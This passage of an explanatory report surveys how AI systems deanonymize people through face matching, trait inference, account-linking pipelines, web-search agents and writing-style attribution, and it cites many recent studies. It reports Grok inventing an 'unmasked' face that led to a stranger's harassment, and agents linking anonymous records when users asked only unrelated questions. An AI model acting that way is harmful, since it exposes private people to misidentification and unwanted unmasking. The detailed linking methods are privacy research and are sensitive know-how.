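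Some open models would be of little use for identifying people even if they always answered. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) tested a mid-sized one, InternVL3.5-14B, on four photos of each celebrity. It named Barack Obama and Donald Trump correctly every time, but Cristiano Ronaldo only once. It never recognised Lionel Messi, and mistook him twice for Ronaldo and once for the actor Chris Hemsworth.

Besides recognizing a person from its training, a model could compare two photos directly. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) gave open models pairs of photos and asked whether both showed the same person. Each test set had 6,000 pairs, half of them matching, so guessing would score 50%.

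| | Best open general model (Qwen2-VL-7B) | Specialist face matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Average over six test sets | 81.1% | 97.3% |
| Photos taken decades apart | 66.0% | 98.3% |
| African faces (separate test) | 60.4% | 98.3% |
| Caucasian faces (separate test) | 76.7% | 99.3% |

Several models scored almost exactly 50%, and the best scored 81%. If the best model's errors fell evenly on matching and non-matching pairs, it would falsely match 19% of strangers, so a search of a million faces would return 190,000 wrong people. Larger models weren't reliably better, as the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL did worse than the 7-billion one. *Face-Human-Bench* (2025) also found weaknesses in general models, which came close to specialist models on easy photos but did poorly across changes of pose and age, on lookalikes and on partly covered faces.

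Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel left out commercial models because of the licences on the photo sets, so the leading ones could perform much better than this. That difference may not matter much, since an agent that can send the photo to a face-matching service doesn't need to match faces itself. Somebody could also train a model to recognise particular people. *DP^2-VL* (2026) introduces a test for that threat, using about 25 photos each of 70 people. It measures whether a model further trained on someone's private photos can later identify the person and their affiliations.

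### Services that do match faces

Clearview AI, an American company, collected photos from across the web and sells searches of them mainly to police and other government agencies. In *60 miliard tváří*, Vlačihová puts the collection at 60 billion faces. A false match rate of one in a million would then produce 60,000 false candidates per search, though many would be repeated photos of the same people. Clearview uses a threshold to exclude weaker matches. In Grother's illustration, a search at a threshold of 45 returns nothing, and the investigator may then accept weaker matches by lowering it to 42, which gives two leads to check.

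Clearview's service can miss people even when they are in its database. In NIST's test, Clearview's 2024 algorithm missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males when the stored photo showed them in their early teens and the new one was taken ten years later. It was most accurate for people between 30 and 60.

PimEyes lets anyone upload a photo of a face and find web pages with similar faces, often with names beside the pictures. One result from her employer's staff page would be enough to identify Ilse. In 2024 two Harvard students built a demonstration called I-XRAY, which connected camera glasses to PimEyes, a language model and people-search sites, and could find a passer-by's name and address. The glasses supplied only the camera, and existing services did the identification, so a glasses maker cannot prevent this just by leaving out face recognition.

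Clearview is moving towards the same combination. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a prototype that could follow a face match with automated research into the person's online identity, background and associates. A false match would then be harder to notice, because the investigator would receive a detailed and possibly accurate account of the wrong person.

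Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or surveillance camera footage. "Untargeted" means gathering whatever faces turn up rather than looking for a particular person. The ban applies to how a database is built, so it doesn't outlaw every search of an existing database.

Any such rule is harder to enforce against a foreign company. Vlačihová calls Clearview a test of Europe's older data protection law, the GDPR, and judges that the test is going badly. In Britain the company is contesting a fine and an order to delete data. According to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, it argues that its technology doesn't monitor anyone's behaviour and that the deletion order could end its business. The argument about monitoring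 matters because British data protection law applies to companies abroad when they monitor the behaviour of people in Britain. The threat to the business is at least plausible, since web pages rarely state where the person in a photo lives, which would make it hard to tell whose data to delete.

### Police and immigration use

US agencies use face matching to find missing people and to check strangers on the street. The Bureau of Indian Affairs was using Clearview months before it published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person cases, according to bureau records cited in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026). Immigration agents have a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that scans a face and searches several government databases. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026), an opinion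 piece critical of the large immigration operation in Minnesota in 2026, reports that agents used the app there.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also plans to give local police an app that checks a person's immigration status from their face (Cox, 2026, *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*). Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026) reports that the plan involves more than 1,200 departments in 32 states and a database of 250 million records. At a false match rate of one in a million, the simple formula predicts 250 false candidates per scan. The real threshold, which is the most important unknown here, may be far stricter.

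Some police have treated a face match as conclusive. In 2023, officers in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, relied on one to arrest a man for allegedly trying to lure a child away from a restaurant, although he told them he had been more than 300 miles away. He was later cleared and is now suing, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, which counts over a dozen such arrests in recent years. A Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail is also suing. Her complaint alleges that North Dakota police relied on a match as probable cause without corroborating it (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

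A dozen known cases don't give an error rate, because nobody has published the number of searches behind them and many mistakes never reach a court. But they do show what goes wrong, as when the police gave a match more weight than an alibi 300 miles away, although independent evidence like that could expose a lookalike.

### Faces that AI invents

On 7 January 2026, a masked ICE agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Within hours, pictures of the agent without a mask spread online. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reported that users of X had asked the chatbot Grok to "unmask" him, and Grok had produced a face. Lead Stories (2026) traced the pictures to screenshots of a video in which he wore the mask, and found that nobody had recorded him without it before or after the shooting.

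People then attached a name to the invented face. A gun shop owner in Springfield, Missouri, who had that name was flooded with messages on Facebook. According to Gizmodo, he told a local newspaper that he wasn't in Minnesota, didn't work for ICE and had "20 inches of hair". The publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune has the same name, and the newspaper had to state that the agent had no known affiliation with it. PolitiFact gave its lowest rating, Pants on Fire, to the claim that the images showed the agent. It is unclear who first connected the name to the face, or whether anyone used a face-search service to do so.

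Even a better model could not recover the part of a face hidden by a mask, because the photo contains no information about the mouth and chin, and many lower faces fit the same eyes and forehead. An image generator fills in a plausible one and draws it as sharply as the parts the camera recorded. Face-matching software can legitimately compare the visible half of a masked face, with a higher risk of error. If it were given the completed picture, it would also score the invented half, and might rank a stranger with a similar jaw above the person in the photo.

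## Linking a pseudonymous account to a person

Most pseudonymous accounts don't show their owner's face. Anyone trying to identify the person behind Ilse's rowing account would have to use only her posts to find the same person elsewhere under a real name. Researchers first did this at scale with film ratings, and newer systems based on language models still follow the same basic method.

### The Netflix Prize attack

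In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered a million dollars for a better way to predict which films its customers would like. It gave contestants about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, roughly an eighth of its customers. The records listed film titles, star ratings and dates, but no names.

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed how little an attacker needs to pick out one subscriber's record. The attacker knows a few films the person has seen, roughly what they thought of each and roughly when they rated it. A program then scores every record in the data against that knowledge:

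score = sum over the known films of w × (e^(−rating gap / 1.5) + e^(−date gap / 30))

The rating gap is in stars and the date gap in days. The weight w is 1 / log(number of subscribers who rated the film), so films with fewer ratings count for more. Suppose Ilse has told a colleague about a blockbuster that 100,000 subscribers rated and a rowing documentary that only 100 did. With natural logarithms, the weights are 0.087 for the blockbuster and 0.217 for the documentary. A record that matches the blockbuster perfectly gets 0.17 points for it, while one that is off by one star and ten days on the documentary gets 0.27.

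Some record always has the highest score, even if Ilse's isn't in the data, just as a face search always ranks some photo first. The program therefore names a match only if the winner stands out:

(best score − second-best score) / standard deviation of all scores > 1.5

To test this rule, Narayanan and Shmatikov ran the program once with the target's record in the data and once without it. The program usually found the record the first time and reported no match the second time.

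Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of the Netflix records, even if two ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. These figures come from simulations in which the attacker's knowledge was drawn from the Netflix records themselves. In a more realistic test, Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film site IMDb with the Netflix data and found two apparent matches. In these two cases, the best-matching record scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the second-best, while for nearly all the other users the gap was 2 or less. Nobody confirmed the matches, but gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance. One of the matched records also contained ratings of political and religious films that the IMDb user had not rated publicly.

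The attack depended on both sites storing the same kind of data. Each recorded a film, a star rating and a date, so a program could compare the entries directly. It could not do that with a post in which Ilse writes that she fell asleep during "the one about the Oxford crew". A person would have had to read the post, identify the film and guess the rating, then do the same for every other account on the forum.

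### Traits from ordinary posts

Language models can infer where someone lives from passing remarks. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains about getting stuck at an intersection on the way to work, waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 concluded that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

The study's main test used 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments. Researchers read the profiles and labelled up to eight traits in each, including age, occupation, location and income. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of the labels, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2%. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). GPT-4 cost a hundredth as much as the human labellers and took 1/240 of the time.

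These percentages measure agreement with people who had read the same accounts. A Reddit user who lied about their age could have fooled both the labellers and the model. The test also left out traits that the labellers could not infer with reasonable certainty. The results are good evidence that a 2023 model could read clues about as well as a careful person, and there is little reason to think current models are worse.

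Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to remove the place names, ages, organisations and similar details it detected in the comments. GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%, because local slang and habits remained.

A list of traits is still not a name. In Ilse's made-up city, her sex, age and job still left 60 candidates.

Errors also accumulate. If each of eight traits were right 85.5% of the time, independently of the others, all eight would be right for only about 29% of people. A program that required all eight to match would usually reject the right person. The matching has to tolerate mistakes, as the Netflix score did.

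### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

Lermen and colleagues built a four-stage system that does this with ordinary text. It can start from either a name or an account. This invented example starts from a name. Ilse's manager has seen her professional page and wants to know whether she is behind any of the 20,000 accounts on the rowing forum.

In the extraction step, a language model reads each account's posts and writes a short profile that leaves out small talk. For Ilse's handle, it records that the person works nights, gets pet medicine at staff price, has a diabetic cat, rows in a double scull and lives by a river. It also summarises her professional page, which lists a veterinary nursing diploma and two animal hospitals with dates.

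**Search.** A second model turns each profile into a list of numbers called an embedding, much as face-matching software turns a face into a template. Profiles with similar meanings get similar numbers, so "pet medicine at staff price" is fairly close to "veterinary nurse", though the phrases share no words. Comparing embeddings takes little computation, so the system can compare Ilse's page with all 20,000 accounts and keep the nearest 100. Her pseudonymous account ranks fourteenth, behind several vets and a man who sells dog food.

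**Reason.** A model reads the shortlist and picks the most likely account, or none. It rules out the vets because they write about running their own practices. It picks Ilse's account because she started complaining there about a new night rota in the same month that, according to her page, she moved to the second hospital. A more capable and expensive model then checks the match between the page and the account in detail.

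In the calibration step, the checking model gives the match a confidence of 0.91. The system returns Ilse's handle if the manager has set the threshold at 0.90, but returns no match if the threshold is 0.95.

The threshold serves the same purpose as the gap rule in the Netflix attack, and the embedding replaces the score. The new steps are the initial reading and the second, closer reading of a few candidates. The system relies mainly on what people write about rather than on writing style, which is a separate kind of evidence.

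### From LinkedIn to Hacker News

Such a system is hard to test on properly anonymous accounts because researchers need to know who owns them. Lermen and colleagues instead used people whose profiles on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts. The researchers then gave the system 987 LinkedIn profiles, one at a time, and it had to find each person's Hacker News account among about 89,000 active ones.

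They compared it with an adaptation of the Netflix attack. The table shows each method's recall at three levels of precision.

| Method | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search only | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Search, then reasoning | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

In the last column, the full system finds about 445 people and gets four or five wrong. Search alone finds 43, and the adapted Netflix attack finds one.

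The older method failed even though a language model had already turned the Hacker News posts into a table of 332 possible attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages. The method ranked the right account first for 5.1% of people, but its gap rule could not separate those correct matches from the wrong ones. Search alone has a milder form of the same problem. It produces good shortlists, but two profiles can be very similar without belonging to the same person, so its recall falls sharply when the attacker can tolerate few mistakes.

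The 45.1% figure is rough because at 99% precision a few errors determine where the threshold falls. In a separate analysis that varied the size of the candidate pool, Lermen and colleagues found 33.0% recall at the same precision with all 89,000 accounts. Search alone reached 4.2% under the same conditions, so reasoning clearly helps.

That analysis also shows that recall falls slowly as the pool of candidates grows. At 90% precision, the full system found 68.3% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000. Over the whole range of pool sizes tested, recall fell by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase. If the trend continued, recall would be about 45% among a million candidates. Nobody has tested the system on a pool of that size, and Lermen and colleagues call a similar projection for Reddit coarse.

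### One Reddit user, cut in two

People who advertise their LinkedIn page are a small and unusual group. To get a larger sample, Lermen and colleagues split individual Reddit accounts in half and asked the system to match the halves. The correct matches are known with certainty, but two halves of one account are probably more alike than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps separate.

The first of these tests, again about films, used 9,781 people who had posted in Reddit's main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones, such as a forum for horror fans. A language model turned their posts into lists of films with estimated ratings and dates, and the system had to match each person's list from the main forum to their list from the smaller ones. Matching was hard because nearly half had mentioned only one film in both places. Overall recall was 8.5% at 90% precision and 2.8%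 at 99%.

The average hides a steep rise:

| Films mentioned in both places | People | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% |

Someone who often discusses films under two names is therefore far easier to link than someone who does so once. The system in this test used only opinions about films, but real accounts also mention jobs, towns and pets.

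The second test split each account into an earlier and a later half. Each half had at least 100 comments, and the researchers removed a year of comments between them so that the halves would not discuss the same news. This is like someone abandoning an account and later starting a new one. The system had to match 5,000 earlier halves against 10,000 later ones, 5,000 of which were decoys. It linked about a third of the people at 99% precision. The Netflix-style method, which compared the forums where people had posted, linked almost nobody even at 90% precision.

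Much of that success came from calibrating with a tournament instead of asking a model how confident it was in each match. A model compared two proposed matches at a time and judged which was more plausible, and after 15 rounds the system had ranked the matches from safest to most doubtful. This needs a large batch of targets, so it would suit someone unmasking a whole forum but not Ilse's manager. In the film test, however, a tournament run by a smaller model did worse than the stronger model's own confidence scores.

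### An agent with a search engine

In all of these tests, the system is given a list that contains the right answer. An agent on the open web has to find the candidates itself. Lermen and colleagues gave such an agent summaries of 338 Hacker News users who, again, had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, handles, personal websites and the titles of the users' own projects, but left in employers, universities, interests and the names of colleagues.

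The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly, or 67%, and 25 wrongly, which gives a precision of 90%. It abstained in nearly all the other cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so each correct name cost roughly $1.50 to $6.

The AI did less well on Reddit. Of 25 academics, it named 13 correctly and five wrongly. Of 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn page to get advice on their CV, it named nine correctly and one wrongly. After the researchers removed direct identifiers, many people in the second group had little left in their posts except general remarks about software jobs. The samples are small, but like the film test, they suggest that how much someone has revealed matters at least as much as which site they use.

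These experiments can't separate the agent's contribution from the search engine's. They also can't rule out that the models' training data included information about the same people. Lermen and colleagues point out that models did better in the matching tests when they reasoned for longer, which suggests that memory was not the whole explanation. Later work, described below, measured memory directly and found that it plays a substantial part.

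### Scientists who talked to an AI interviewer

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI system asked professionals how they used AI at work. The company had removed some identifying details. The interviewer asked the 125 scientists in the group to describe a recent research project from the first idea to the final result, which is close to asking for a paper's abstract.

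In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used one model to pick out the 24 interviews that mentioned published work. An agent then searched the web for matching publications and rated its confidence in each. It gave its top rating to seven interviews. Li compared the papers with the transcripts and accepted six, because the methods, timelines and team make-up matched in fine detail. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

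Finding the paper doesn't always identify the person. Some of the matches were theses, which have a single author, but a paper with five authors leaves five possible interviewees unless the transcript shows who did what.

Some of the scientists had admitted that they lacked confidence in their technical skills, and others had criticised colleagues. Li told Anthropic about the matches a day after the release and suggested taking the data down. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to have their transcripts published, and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It changed the description of the dataset to make the consent clearer and, as of early January 2026, had done nothing else. The participants' consent partly justifies this reply, but probably few of them knew what an agent could do with a description of their project.

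Lermen and colleagues later tried their own agent on 33 of the scientists, those who had discussed past research. It named 11 people, but two had academic profiles that contradicted their transcripts, which left nine, or 27% of the 33. Li's success rate was almost the same, at 25%, because Li had selected fewer interviews. Out of all 125 scientists, the count rose from six to nine.

These matches are less certain than those from Hacker News because there are no known identities to check them against, and the researchers could not ask Anthropic for the names. In both studies, a researcher compared the transcript with the agent's candidate and judged whether they matched. A person checking a plausible candidate will tend to find points of agreement, and another scientist in the same narrow field might also have matched. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*,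 also confirmed six cases in this dataset, but they cannot tell whether these are the same six that Li found because nobody publishes the identities.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. The first pass produced 124 confident answers, but in 60 of them the agent had merely found Anthropic's dataset online. Wen and Li accepted a match only if the same name came up in at least three of four separate runs, which left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. Some of these could still be wrong, because repeating the search filters out lucky guesses but not mistakes the agent makes every time.

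They therefore built a test with known answers, using 822 people who had answered questions on Reddit under their real names and linked to their own web pages. A language model wrote an invented interview with each person, using facts from those pages but no names. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones. The five best set-ups, including those using the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, identified 47% to 48% of the people.

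The gap between 3.4% and 48% comes mostly from who the people are, although strict checking and a smaller model also lowered the first figure. The 822 include many journalists, filmmakers and company founders, who want strangers to find them, while most of the original 1,250 are ordinary employees. Even within the 822, confident answers correctly identified 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors, averaged over all the set-ups. A professor's subject and university often point to one person, whereas knowing the film an actor appeared in still leaves a large cast to choose from.

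When Wen and Li switched off web search, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash still identified between 15% and 28% of the people from what they had learned in training. With search on, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash often included the right name in their first query, before seeing any results. Blocking web search is therefore only a partial defence for well-known people. It would probably protect Ilse well, because a model is unlikely to have learned much about one veterinary nurse.

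Wen and Li further redacted 143 of the interviews in which at least one model had identified the interviewee, masking names, places and organisations. At least one model still named the right person in 85% of them. As in the Reddit comments that Staab and colleagues studied, the identifying details were in ordinary phrases, such as a job described together with a project and a number of years.

### Linking that nobody asked for

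In the cases described so far, someone was trying to identify a person. Ko and colleagues tested whether agents also link records when the user has requested something else. They first repeated the Netflix attack with general-purpose agents to see whether these could manage without a specially designed formula. The agents got 1,000 Netflix records, a few noisy facts about one subscriber, and plain-English instructions to compare films, ratings and dates. They could write and run code but could not search the web.

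| Films known to the attacker | Classical method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5–91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 8 | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

Comparing the agent's 79.2% with the classical method's 56.0% slightly overstates the agent's advantage. The dates in this test were up to 21 days off, but that version of the classical method tolerated errors of only 14 days. With a tolerance of 21 days, it scored 60.2%. Claude 4.5 did no better than either version, and its results varied widely between samples. With more films, all the methods work. The clear advantage is therefore limited to one model working from very few films, in a pool far smaller than the original 480,189 records. The more important finding is probably that an agent matched a well-known piece of research without an expert to design the method.

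For the main question, Ko and colleagues built a benchmark called InferLink. Each case has two small tables of ten people, one anonymous and one not, and exactly one person appears in both. One pair of tables might hold a shop's purchases by customer number and a set of anonymous product reviews. The researchers used 60 such pairs and put three different requests to the agent:

- a harmless question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more;
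- a request to find anyone who appears in both tables;
- a request to find one particular customer in the anonymous table.

When asked the harmless question, Claude 4.5 still identified the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the kind of clue in the tables. The older o4-mini did so in 25% to 50% of cases, and GPT-5 in 0% to 25%. When the user asked for a match without naming anyone, GPT-5's rate rose to 80% to 90%. The tables were the same, so its earlier, lower rate was due to the wording of the request.

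It is debatable how far the first result counts as a failure. Ko and colleagues kept only tasks that needed both tables, and the obvious way to find out whether reviewers spend more is to match reviewers to customers. An analyst might do the same without thinking of it as unmasking anyone. But the user still gets an answer that links an anonymous review to a customer, whether or not they wanted one. Ilse would have reason to object if her employer asked an agent to compare an anonymous staff survey with the night rota.

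An instruction to protect privacy cut Claude 4.5's rate on the harmless questions from 77% to 7%, and Claude still did the task nearly as well. When the user asked for a particular customer, the same instruction cut the rate from 98% to 3%, but Claude's score for completing the task also fell by more than half. GPT-5's rate on those requests fell from 85% to 2%, and its usefulness fell much less than Claude's.

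The tables are tiny and artificial, so Ko and colleagues also tested real data. They selected 40 search histories from the logs that the internet company AOL released in 2006, choosing histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. For ten of these, an agent with web access found a name that the researchers could support with public evidence. It also identified one person from 30 masked ChatGPT conversations. This identification is unusually well confirmed because the conversations came from the researchers' own group, whose members they knew.

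### People who had already linked their accounts

The strongest results in this section come from people who had once publicly linked their pseudonymous account to their real name. Lermen and colleagues say such people are probably easier to identify than the average user, since they may never have cared about anonymity. Even with the link removed, their posts may still contain identifying details, such as facts about their employer. Recall is therefore likely to be lower for people who are trying to stay anonymous.

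Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over better to cautious people, because there is no obvious reason why a system that abstains when the evidence is thin would wrongly name them more often than careless people. That may be right, but precision would still fall. In the Hacker News test, 99% precision meant about 445 correct names and four or five wrong ones. If cautious people were ten times harder to find and the number of wrong names stayed the same, the system would get about 45 right and precision would be about 91%. It would be lower still if some of the people had no account in the pool.

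## Recognising an author by writing style

A person's writing style may stay the same when the subject changes, but the linking systems in the last section made little use of style. Suppose a local newspaper prints an unsigned letter about the dog breeder outside Ilse's city. The letter mentions no cat, boat or night shift, but its wording may still resemble its author's other writing. Stylometry is the measurement of such writing habits.

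Authorship attribution means working out which person on a list, such as the 40 people who work at Ilse's animal hospital, wrote a text. Authorship verification means working out whether the same person wrote two texts, such as the letter and one of Ilse's forum posts. In the open case, the author may not be on the list, so the program needs a rule for when to name nobody, like the one in the Netflix attack.

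### Style and subject matter

A model can identify an author from content alone, without using style. For example, few people could have written a letter explaining how to dose newborn puppies with an unusual heart drug, however it was phrased. In *Ask an LLM*, Carrigan gave Claude Opus 4.5 a page of an unpublished academic draft. The model concluded that the author was probably a sociologist or social theorist, partly because the page cited the sociologist Margaret Archer and used her terminology.

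The distinction between style and content matters in practice because someone who leaves out identifying details can still be recognised by their style. However, *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) calls it an open question whether the two can be fully separated, and mentions earlier researchers who struggled to transfer a writer's style to a new text without changing its content.

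### Two passages compared by hand

Here is an invented post by Ilse on the rowing forum:

> The river was too high on Sunday, so we stayed ashore, which was a pity since the light was lovely. Still, we did get the boat cleaned, and since nobody else was about, we had the hose to ourselves.

And here is part of the unsigned letter:

> The kennels are never heated, which is cruel since the pups arrive in January. Still, the inspector did come, and since he gave no warning, he saw the whole place as it is.

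The passages have no subject in common, but some of their habits match.

| | Forum post | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 39 | 33 |
| Words per sentence | 19.5 | 16.5 |
| Commas per 100 words | 12.8 | 12.1 |
| "The" per 100 words | 10.3 | 12.1 |
| "Since" where "because" would do | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Most of this means little in texts so short, where a single comma changes the rate by about three points. The choice of "since" is more useful. Suppose Ilse picks it over "because" 80% of the time and a typical writer 25% of the time. The probability of using it twice is 0.64 for Ilse and 0.0625 for a typical writer, so the letter's two uses are about ten times as likely if Ilse wrote it. This isn't enough to identify her among many possible authors, because about 1,250 of 20,000 typical writers would also have used "since" both times.

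### How programs measure style

Programs do the same with far more features. Modern stylometry began in the early 1960s, when the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace worked out who wrote the disputed Federalist papers. Much of the later work counts function words, such as "the", "of" and "since", which say little about the subject. A common measure, Burrows' Delta, first expresses each word's rate as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average writer. It then averages the differences:

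distance = average over all words of |z(text A) − z(text B)|

If writers use "the" 6 times per 100 words on average, with a standard deviation of 1, then rates of 7 and 5.5 have z-scores of 1 and −0.5, so that word contributes a difference of 1.5.

Other programs count short runs of characters, which reflect spelling, word endings and punctuation. These runs also reflect the topic, since "kenn" is common in any text about kennels.

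Researchers create a learned style embedding by training a neural network to give similar numbers to texts by the same author, rather than to texts with similar meanings. The network learns which features to use, and it can learn topic instead of style, because someone who always writes about rowing can be matched by topic alone. To prevent this, some researchers hide the content words during training or train on paraphrases that differ only in style. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) uses embeddings designed to ignore topic, but accuracy still fell on Reddit communities that were not in the training data.

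The newest method is to ask a language model who wrote the text. This needs no writing samples, because the model relies on what it learned in training. It works badly with small models. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026), the best of three open models picked the right name for 43.3% of texts when given three candidates and 8.0% when given fifteen. Random guessing would have been right for 33.3% and 6.7%.

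### A hundred thousand blogs

Before 2012, methods based only on writing style had distinguished at most about 300 authors. *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012) raised that to 100,000. In *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), Narayanan explains that the study's program turned each blog post into about 1,200 numbers, using function words and grammar but avoiding words tied to a topic. The researchers removed three posts from a blog and tested whether the program could identify which of the 100,000 blogs they came from.

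The program's first guess was right 20% of the time, compared with 0.001% for random guessing, and the right blog was among its top 20 guesses 35% of the time. When the program could decline to guess, more than 80% of the guesses it made were right, but it identified only about 10% of the authors.

A harder test used about 2,000 pairs of blogs, each pair listed on its owner's Google profile. The program had to match one whole blog to the other, which might differ in subject and tone, and it was right about 12% of the time. When it was allowed to give no answer, just over half of the matches it did give were correct.

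### Testing whether two texts share an author

PAN, a series of shared tasks in which research teams compete on the same data, made verification a standard test. Its 2021 edition had 73,000 pairs of English fan-fiction texts by about 278,000 authors. Fan-fiction writers often write about several fictional worlds, so researchers can vary the subject while keeping the author the same. The 2022 and 2023 editions had only 112 authors each but compared different kinds of text, including writing with speech in 2023. According to the *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), a task on detecting AI-written text succeeded the verification series in 2024. PAN's *Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis 2026* (2026) covers the related task of finding where in a document one author stops and another begins.

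*AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) is a larger test of both attribution and verification, with 428,150 texts by 153,825 people in ten languages. Most texts were between 11 and 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The researchers tried 50 methods, including many embeddings but none of the leading commercial models. Given one text and nearly 22,000 others to search, the best method ranked another text by the same author in its top five 25.8% of the time. A method that counted short runs of characters did so 19.7% of the time.

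Verification looks much better, with an equal error rate of 7.6%, meaning that the program wrongly accepts 7.6% of pairs by different authors and wrongly rejects the same share of pairs by the same author. But comparing one letter with all 22,000 texts would produce about 1,660 false matches. Many of the different-author pairs are presumably in different languages, which makes them easy to reject.

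Programs verify authorship more accurately when they have more text. In *GerAV* (2026), a test of authorship verification in German, accuracy was nine percentage points higher when programs compared collections of an author's messages instead of single messages. A small open model trained for the task beat GPT-5 by three points.

### Columnists who recognised themselves

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished column into Claude Opus 4.7, and it identified her as the author. *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, her article in The Argument, reports that the model also identified her from a school progress report, a film review, a college application essay from 15 years earlier and about 500 words of a fantasy novel. She had turned memory off, and a friend got the same result for the column on his own computer.

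FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude identified from 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel. *Claude knows who you are* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Claude also identified Stevens from his writing, even though he calls himself "one of the most minor Internet personalities". Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that a model identified a journalist from part of a 2019 book, but this is weaker evidence because the book may have been in the model's training data.

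*Claude Opus can now identify an author from their writing* reports that Claude recognised its writer on his usual topics but not from a piece of his short fiction. Claude also failed to identify Piper's friends who had published little under their own names. For one friend, it named two other members of the same private chat group, including Piper. A reader suggested that Claude guesses Piper so readily because she is known for this kind of test. That might explain some of her results, but it can't explain why Claude recognised other writers.

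### Naming the author from a single text

A large study in November gave much better evidence. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time, with no web access and no list of candidates. Their largest set was 15,136 anonymous peer reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, so no model could have memorised the answers.

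| Kind of text | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.4% | 48.8% |
| New research papers (any co-author counts) | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% |
| New stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% |
| New Reddit comments of 200 words or more | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% |
| New published peer reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% |

For the Reddit comments, the correct answer was a username, which may be a pseudonym. Fable named the author more often when the story was longer, succeeding on 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

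### Style, subject or fame

How much a person appears in the training data largely determines whether a model can recognise their writing. Fable correctly attributed all 34 stories by writers with at least 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but only 4% of stories by writers with no profile there. People don't need to be famous to be recognised, though. On Reddit, Fable's accuracy was 69% for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same community within a year, and 2% for people who had not posted there at all. Desai and colleagues also asked models to rate how familiar each name was. Fable identified 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated most familiar and none by people it rated unfamiliar. Ilse's chances of being recognised therefore depend on how much she posts and whether the forum was in the training data.

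Familiarity alone can't tell a model which of the many people it knows wrote a particular text. To see how much the topic contributes, the researchers took 34 new papers and asked Opus 5.5 to name two people who worked on each problem. Opus named at least one co-author for 12% of the papers when it saw five keywords, and for 53% when it saw the title and abstract. It did so for 76% when it saw the whole text and was asked who wrote it. Style doesn't explain all of that last increase, because the full text also contains methods and citations. Citations can be very revealing, as Fable named 80% of the published reviewers who cited their own work but 17% of the others.

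To better separate style from content, the researchers had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to hide the author's style without changing the meaning, then asked Opus 5.5 to name the authors again.

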